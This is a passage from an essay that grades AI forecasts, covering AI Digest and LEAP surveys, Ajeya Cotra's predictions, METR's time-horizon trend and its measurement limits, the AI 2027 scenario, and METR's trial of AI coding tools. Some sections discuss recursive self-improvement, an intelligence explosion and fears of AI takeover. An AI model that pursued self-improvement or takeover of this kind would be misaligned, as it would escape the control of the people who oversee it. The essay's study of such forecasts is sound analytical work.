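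The organisers had also wrongly told respondents that the best score so far was 35%. The US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, as Binksmith and colleagues later acknowledged. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which would have meant a forecast of 72% from the correct starting point, so the error may account for about half of the 20-point miss.

On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, respondents forecast higher scores than models achieved. Some argued that this kind of problem suits models trained to reason at length, or that companies put extra effort into a benchmark they like to advertise. Others started from a score of 72% and reasoned that benchmark scores approach the maximum quickly once they start to rise.

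The 72% came from OpenAI's model o3, which the company announced in December 2024 while the survey was open. But o3 had five attempts at each problem, and the survey's rules allowed only one. The best score under those rules was about 62% that month and only 70% the following May. Anyone who started from 72% was therefore using a score that no eligible result would reach for at least four months.

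Epoch AI gave less weight to this and was puzzled by the overestimate, because it thought most of the respondents' arguments were correct. It noted that 87% of the problems had been solved at least once by some model in its own tests. To reach the median forecast of 88%, a single model would have had to solve slightly more problems than all of those models combined, with one attempt at each. The statistical forecast of 87% by Pimpale and colleagues was too high by almost as much, so the respondents' enthusiasm can't be the only explanation for the overestimate.

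### FrontierMath before and after o3

The FrontierMath forecast looks like the most accurate of the five, partly by chance. Respondents who answered before OpenAI announced o3, when the best score was 2%, gave a median forecast about 30 points too low. OpenAI then announced that o3 had scored about 24%, already higher than those respondents had expected for the end of 2025. Later respondents gave a median about 10 points too high. The errors of the two groups partly offset each other in the combined median of 40%.

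Respondents who answered before the announcement made the same mistake that the Hypermind forecasters made with MATH in 2021. The benchmark was new, all scores were close to zero, and there was no trend to extend. Expecting human-level AI by 2030 did little to improve their forecasts.

The starting score again misled the later group. It came from OpenAI's own measurement of o3, while the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most about 19%. Epoch AI's analyst had also expected a score well above 50% by the end of 2025. He had assumed that models would solve most of the graduate-level problems, but the benchmark's difficulty levels poorly predicted which problems a model could solve.

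Forecasters remained uncertain until almost the end of 2025. In late October, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* gave a 27% chance of a score of 40% or more. The best score did reach 40%, a result that carried 1.9 bits of surprise for a forecast made about two months ahead. The last estimate on Metaculus' question of the same name was 42.4%, but it came from only 22 people.

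### Revenue, biological risk and public concern

The survey's largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve). The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

Respondents were told that the starting figure was about $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the end-of-2024 figure at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, and it grew 4.8-fold. Growth of 3.4-fold from the correct starting point would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains some of the error, but not most of it.

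Respondents might also have confused annualised revenue with full-year revenue, which would be lower. Epoch AI doubted this because nine of the 33 people who explained their forecasts clearly used annualised revenue, and only two clearly used full-year revenue. Anyone who just multiplied the starting figure would also have got the same answer under either reading. OpenAI's projection, which the organisers showed to respondents, was $11.6 billion for 2025.

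Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The share of ranges that contained it was 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Only 111 people gave a usable range for revenue, but they were clearly overconfident.

The survey also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. The median forecast was a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance for autonomy, the ability to act without human direction. Both levels rose. The median forecast was only a 30% chance that the level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but the organisers ruled that it had.

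Epoch AI treats this as a substantial underestimate. It found that respondents had reasonably doubted that models would invent new kinds of threat, but had not expected them to give much help to someone with only basic training. Such help was enough to meet the definition. As a single forecast, though, 30% isn't bad, since it amounts to 1.7 bits of surprise.

The ruling was also open to dispute. OpenAI replaced its risk framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question ambiguous because the new framework had different categories. They had to drop a question about persuasion after OpenAI stopped tracking it. Since the questions were about what OpenAI would report, respondents had to predict the company's decisions as well as its models' abilities. Several respondents thought OpenAI would be reluctant to announce a higher risk.

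Respondents overestimated public concern. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and under 0.5% named computers or advancing technology in 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, about the share that named crime or education that April. The result was about 0.6%. Some who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and safety worries to get the public's attention.

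Ajeya Cotra made similar mistakes, although she came third in the survey. In Planned Obsolescence she reports that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, which she predicted would be about $17 billion. Metaculus forecasters had instead been too cautious about benchmarks and slightly too optimistic about economic effects. Revenue depends on demand, which OpenAI's own staff had badly misjudged when they released ChatGPT.

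### The LEAP panel

Most AI Digest respondents were enthusiasts who had chosen to take part. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a better guide to what a wider range of informed people expect. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists.

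Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast before the institute had published it.

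But that section had only 15 problems. According to a comment under the institute's post, the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, so the experts were off by about three. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The question also counts the best score by any model, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

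The commenter concluded that AI as a whole had improved less than the score suggested. That may be right, but the question was about the best single model, and the experts' forecasts for that were far too low. They also disagreed widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

A few months later, the panel forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When it opened, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours.

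On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was above the public's forecast and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. The forecasts could still be right, but only if progress is very slow for the rest of the year.

The panel's longer-term forecast implies slower growth than its shorter-term one. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Some forecasters may have expected progress to slow down, but some may also have chosen round dates without checking whether their two answers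 were consistent.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year, including a median of 24 hours for METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at just under five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her estimate because progress might recently have sped up. She gave a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40.

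Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. One more doubling would reach Cotra's forecast, with ten months left in the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she withdrew the forecast and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The new measurement was very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and for many of the long tasks it had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. Cotra relied more on Opus 4.6 having solved 14 of those 19 tasks at least once. She also admits that METR, where she now works, may be unable to make tasks hard enough to test her revised forecast, which is more aggressive than her first.

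Cotra also predicted annualised revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She describes this as about fivefold growth, but growth from $30.5 billion to $110 billion is only 3.6-fold. Her range includes a repeat of 2025's 4.8-fold growth.

For each of five kinds of work, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and a harder one she thought had about a 20% chance. She graded all ten forecasts in August, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol, and published the results in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

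| Kind of work | Easier task (80%) | Status on 13 August | Harder task (20%) | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Organising | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
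| Making games | A simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | A very good ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | A paper for a top journal | Arguably done |

The last entry shows how hard such forecasts are to score. By August, AI systems had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and formal proof checkers had confirmed them. Cotra at first announced that AI had done what her forecast described. Several people objected that AI couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she decided that AI had met the forecast in spirit, but a strict judge could reasonably disagree.

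The birthday party forecast is hard to resolve for a different reason. Each part of the job seems easy for current models, yet Cotra found no documented case of one doing the whole job. Perhaps nobody has wanted to pay for the computing and set-up, in which case the lack of examples doesn't show that models can't do it.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table gives only modest support for that. If her probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it had completed two or three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones, which is roughly what one would expect if her forecasts were correct. She hadn't said when during the year she expected AI to complete each task, so there is no August forecast to compare with these results.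 The case for faster progress rests mainly on mathematics and on the software forecast that she had already withdrawn. She also notes that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

Her list ended with some extreme possibilities, including a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. By her definition, the leading company could then dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. She thought such automation unlikely, so if it doesn't happen, that won't show that 10% was too high.

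### The AI Digest survey for 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up its users' work. Entries closed on 25 January, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped run both surveys. The questions are about the situation on 31 December, so nobody can give the forecasts a final score yet.

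Manifold has markets on some of the same questions, which give a rough idea of opinion a few months into the year, though not of what the survey's respondents said. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results on dozens of benchmarks into a single number. The record in January was 154, and Cotra expected it to reach 169 by December. In April, Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a 73% chance of 170 or more.

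In March, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave slightly better than even odds that the doubling time would be under four months. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* gave a more than 80% chance that, in the year's last YouGov poll, more Americans would see mainly drawbacks in AI than mainly benefits.

### Whether forecasters have learned

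The AI Digest respondents predicted benchmarks far better than the Hypermind crowd had in 2021. They may have learned from earlier failures, or they may just have been more optimistic people in a period when optimistic forecasts were more accurate.

LEAP is evidence for the second explanation. Its experts answered a year later than the AI Digest respondents, so they knew about the same advances and more. Yet their forecasts were too low on LiveCodeBench Pro and probably on the time horizon. If the whole field had learned to forecast benchmarks, a broad panel should have done better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because LEAP happened to ask about a benchmark with scores close to zero, and the enthusiasts did just as badly on FrontierMath when its scores were that low.

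Superforecasters show some sign of learning. In the 2022 tournament they gave lower probabilities than the AI experts to all four advances that occurred. In 2026 they expected the eight-hour time horizon two years sooner than the experts did. They also expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028, while the experts said 2030. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the ForecastBench forecast isn't a sign of optimism, because many of them thought the test favours AI and that winning it would mean little. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection comes from the superforecasters' own written reasons. In the LEAP survey of late 2025, where the two groups disagreed, the experts still usually expected more progress.

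A more direct test is to compare optimists and pessimists within the AI Digest survey. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. They were no more accurate, though they should have been if optimism were the whole explanation. Their accuracy score on the benchmark questions averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others, where higher is better. The difference is tiny on a scale that ran from about −6 to 2, and if the groups were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance 39% of the time.

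This is limited evidence against the simplest version of the optimism explanation. Even the "pessimists" were optimistic by most standards, since 90% of all respondents expected human-level machines by 2040. We can't learn from the survey how well people who expect them in 2070 would have done. Five benchmarks is also a very small sample, and results on them tend to rise together.

When people answered probably mattered as much as their outlook. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who expects very rapid progress, came 41st of 413 overall but 8th among the 138 who answered before the o3 announcement. His colleague Jonas Vollmer answered afterwards and came 10th. A single piece of news changed the FrontierMath median by about 40 points.

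Respondents were about right on benchmarks, but those who gave later dates for human-level machines forecast the benchmarks as well as the others did. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that such machines are on track for 2030, the median date, which the AI Futures Project points out would be the naive reading. Epoch AI gives the example of two forecasters, Eli Lifland, whose median date was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that human-level AI is several decades away. They disagree largely about how well a high benchmark score predicts the ability to do real work, so they could make the same correct forecast for RE-Bench and still disagree by decades about when machines will be able to replace AI researchers.

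## METR's time-horizon trend and the AI 2027 scenario

Benchmarks like MMLU stop being useful once the best models score near the top. METR wanted a measure that could keep rising, so in March 2025 it proposed one measured in human working time. METR's trend line soon became one of the most cited forecasts in AI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about 3 seconds. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data to a new format, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing financial trades run thirty times faster.

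METR timed skilled contractors, who had about five years' experience on average, as they did the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so successful attempts of 30 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, the researchers fitted this curve:

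P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped function that equals ½ when x is 0. The model therefore has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, its 50% time horizon. The number β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

A hypothetical model might have a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, using base-2 logarithms. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than that horizon, so the model's chance of completing it is σ(−1.2), or 23%. Its chance on a 15-minute task is 77%, and its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. Real models show a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

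A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models are usually several times faster on tasks they can do. A model with that horizon doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third.

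The people METR timed were also new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on tasks from METR's own codebase, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

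### The seven-month trend as a forecast

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of one month of work, which they count as 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Nobody can check that forecast yet, but the line also gives a predicted horizon for every leading model released since. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Its horizon is 60 minutes on the task suite that METR adopted in January 2026.

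| Model | Release | Seven-month trend | Measured, old tasks | Measured, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | – | About 12 hours |

The time horizons predicted from METR's trend were too low every time. By February 2026, the measured horizon was about 12 hours, nearly four times the predicted 3.2 hours. It had risen from 60 minutes in under a year, doubling about every three months. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, but even the bottom of METR's 95% interval, 5.3 hours, is well above the prediction.

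The new tasks can't be the cause of the miss, because Opus 4.5 was already at about twice the trend on the old ones. METR also corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, which lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The other values in the table predate the correction, but the same proportional cut would still leave Opus 4.5 at 4.4 hours.

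Kwa and colleagues had noted that o3 was above the six-year trend line and that progress might have sped up in 2024. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, which would have put the horizon at 5.4 hours by February 2026. That forecast would still have been too low, but by much less than one based on the six-year trend.

We can't express the forecast error in bits because the interval of 166 to 240 days covers uncertainty about how fast horizons had grown and doesn't include a probability that they would keep growing at that rate.

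The choice of doubling time matters even more for forecasts. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon reaches a month of work in January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, which is METR's estimate for the period since 2024. If it doubles every 207 days, it gets there in spring 2028.

### The change of tasks

The 89-day figure dates from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks. Tasks that would take a person eight hours or more increased from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. On the new suite, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. With the early models lower and the recent ones higher, the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old values for the oldest models.

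In the single-author preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both its old and new task suites. He found that one doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), which would by itself shorten a doubling time of 109 days to about 90. So nearly all of METR's January revision came from the new tasks, and it isn't evidence that AI had started improving faster. The old tasks already showed faster growth since 2024 than over the whole period.

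Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but ended up auditing the data. He collected public records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, and only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Developers of closed models mostly don't disclose their compute, and METR had measured none of the 35 open-weight models in his sample.

Seven systems are too few to show how much of the growth in time horizons comes from compute and how much from better methods. Compute can't keep growing at the same rate forever, and forecasters who don't know how much it contributed can't predict how a slowdown in spending would affect the trend.

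In Costa's records, 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR. If METR chose unrepresentative tasks or timed people badly, the error would affect all 52, so they aren't independent confirmations. Costa says his percentages describe his own sample, not the whole field.

Two other reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual values. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The models in the table were all past that range.

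*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent timing error could make individual horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR had used more capable people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and distort the trend as well as individual horizons.

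### Horizons above 16 hours

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To estimate a 50% horizon, it needs enough tasks that the model fails. If a model solves most of even the longest tasks, its success curve doesn't fall to 50% within the data, and METR has to extrapolate beyond the task lengths it has tested. A small change in the results can then move the estimate by many hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged task suite nearly saturated.

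The last model on the plot was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours. That shows that the seven-month trend was too low, but not by how much. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which also extrapolates METR's trend, excludes every model above 16 hours from its fitted lines. This avoids the bad measurements but also discards the most capable models.

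On 20 November 2026 METR published a new assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the assessment includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

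The longer tasks should help with the 16-hour limit, but they change the measure again, which makes the March 2025 trend harder to score. Costa estimates that detecting even a 10% stretch between METR's first two suites would take about 31 models measured on both.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check, unlike most work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", based on features such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model they tested succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. This is a fair criticism of how the study presents the models' level of ability, but it weakens the forecast less, because Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at a similar rate on both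 halves.

Better evidence now comes from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Fitting METR's kind of curve through those two rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This horizon is far below METR's figures, but it doubles about every five months, faster than the original trend. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation from two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside their range. Still, it suggests that agents were getting much better at hard tasks without becoming much more dependable on easy ones.

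In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and reached a similar figure for OpenAI, 16 minutes at 80% success. His figure for Google is about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam concludes that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. He has a good case at 80% success, but OpenAI's figures support it much less at 50%.

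### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Scenarios are harder to grade than purely numerical forecasts because they predict a sequence of events as well as a number. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, published "What 2026 Looks Like" on LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes how he thought each year from 2022 to 2026 would most likely go.

| Prediction | Outcome |
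|---|---|
| 2022: companies tune large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | Right, with ChatGPT that November |
| 2023: enormous hype, and a rush of investment into new applications | Right |
| 2024: no much larger models, and the hype begins to fade | Mostly wrong, since investment and revenue kept growing |
| 2025: AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Three years late, since Meta's Cicero played at a strong human level in 2022 |
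| 2026: AI assistants that can act for their users become common | Largely right, especially in programming |
| By 2026: AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate ideological territories | Mostly wrong so far |

This is a very good record for 2021, when the Hypermind forecasters badly underestimated the next year's progress on MATH. Kokotajlo foresaw that people would want to talk to language models, a demand OpenAI's own staff underestimated a year later. He was least accurate about society's response, expecting public enthusiasm to fade and propaganda to do far more damage than it did.

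The grades are rough because Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for most of these events and no rule for judging whether predictions like "the hype begins to fade" came true. Someone who split the essay into fifty small claims could get quite a different score, depending on how many easy ones they counted.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. Its systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. They presented the scenario as a plausible course of events, and by the time it was published Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028.

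AI 2027 predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. It also predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. Models had passed that by December, though on a revised version of the test.

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and concluded that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure it later raised to closer to 75%. If progress continued at a constant 65% of that pace from the scenario's publication, the superhuman programmers predicted for March 2027 would arrive around March 2028, or around November 2027 at 75%.

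These dates assume a constant ratio, which the scenario gives little reason to expect. Its main claim is that AI would soon make AI research much faster, and the ordinary progress it describes in 2025 only leads up to that. The speedup could still happen after a slow start, or never happen even if progress in 2025 had closely matched the scenario.

Authors who grade themselves also have a conflict of interest, and they choose which predictions to include and how to average them after they know the results. Jacob Steinhardt admitted to a similar problem when he judged his own MATH question, but he had to judge only one number, whereas the AI Futures Project was grading a whole scenario. The group deserves credit for publishing a grade that showed its scenario had been too fast. An outside judge, using a list of predictions and weights fixed in April 2025, would have been more convincing.

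Outsiders also disagree with each other, because they choose different measures. Naam says AI 2027 projected that models would by now be doing tasks that take months, a more than 100-fold overestimate for real work. But AI 2027 based its chart on METR's kind of benchmark task and, by Naam's own account, warned that real work could be very different. His figure shows how limited the chart is as a guide to real work, but it isn't a fair score for the forecast itself.

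The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the world is several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tests the scenario's main claim much more directly than benchmark scores do.

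METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their central estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it called that figure very uncertain. Few people had expected such a large speed-up. Mowshowitz says that METR's own team hadn't foreseen a substantial one, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

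If the estimate is right, this part of AI 2027 has held up better than its predicted benchmark scores. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. METR cautions that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher research spending explains much of the acceleration. METR, by contrast, was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

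### Dates for general AI

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are the least testable, since nobody can score a predicted date until it passes or AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. We can, however, check how forecasters change their minds.

According to Sarma and colleagues, the expected wait on Metaculus fell from about fifty years to about five by 2025. The crowd's median moved somewhat later before the end of that year. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when AI 2027 came out, and by late 2025 he was saying around 2030. In November 2026 he wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

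A forecast that moves in both directions is a better sign than one that moves earlier every time, as the AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence has. The move to 2030 fitted the evidence, because progress in 2025 was slower than AI 2027 had predicted. But moving the date two years later and then three years earlier within about nineteen months could also mean the forecasters gave too much weight to the latest news. Mother Jones calls the METR report on Anthropic, whose key data isn't public, the most influential new evidence behind the recent alarm.

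The dates also refer to different events. An intelligence explosion is a rapid feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and it could begin before any system met Metaculus's definition of general AI, which includes a robotics requirement. Mother Jones reports that even most people worried about AI takeover think the extreme dangers are a few years away, not a few months.

The median expert on the LEAP panel still puts AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. If 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, Kokotajlo's latest date will have been wrong, but that will be very little evidence about the panel's date, because almost everyone who expects AGI in 2050 also expects no intelligence explosion in 2027.

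## Forecasts that expected too much

Many AI forecasts were too low, but guessing higher would have made forecasters less accurate on some questions. The Hypermind crowd expected slightly too much progress on recognising altered images, and the AI Digest respondents guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. The best-documented case is an experiment in which programmers and outside experts predicted that AI would save time, but using it made the work take longer.

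### METR's trial of AI coding tools

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). On average they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

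Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. When it was, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Afterwards the developers reported how long they had worked, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

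In one task, a program for splitting text into sentences counted each extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned by coin flip to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

The developers chose the tasks before the coin flip. This matters because some earlier studies counted lines of code or changes submitted, and AI can raise both without making anyone more productive, for instance by writing longer code that does the same thing.

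The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Forecast of 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast of 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |

For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the machine-learning experts expected 62 minutes with it and the developers expected 76. The actual figure was 119.

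We can't express the surprise in bits because METR asked for single best guesses. But the experts had detailed information about the experiment and the projects, and most could earn up to $50 for an accurate answer (about a third could earn up to $100). They also had reason to be optimistic. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI sped up coding tasks by 56% and 21%. Those average 38.5%, almost exactly what the experts predicted, though they may not have arrived at their forecast that way.

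The 56% came from building a basic web server, a simple exercise that probably resembles much of the text language models train on. The 21% is harder to dismiss because Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex task of the kind they meet at work. Their estimate was uncertain, but AI clearly saved time. They also found that engineers who spend more hours a day on code were faster with AI, so skill alone is unlikely to explain METR's opposite result.

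The developers in METR's study were slowed down more on tasks they were more familiar with, and they complained that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Screen recordings show that when using AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, but warn that the sample is too small to put much weight on any one.

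The estimate in the last row of the table is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on surveys. After weeks of doing similar jobs with and without AI, the developers still thought it had made them faster. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could judge time reasonably well in general but misjudged the effect of AI.

The trial had only 16 developers, and its 95% interval, from 2% to 39% slower, only just excludes no effect. Becker and colleagues say AI could well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They also expected better models to change the result, possibly soon.

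### The 2026 follow-up

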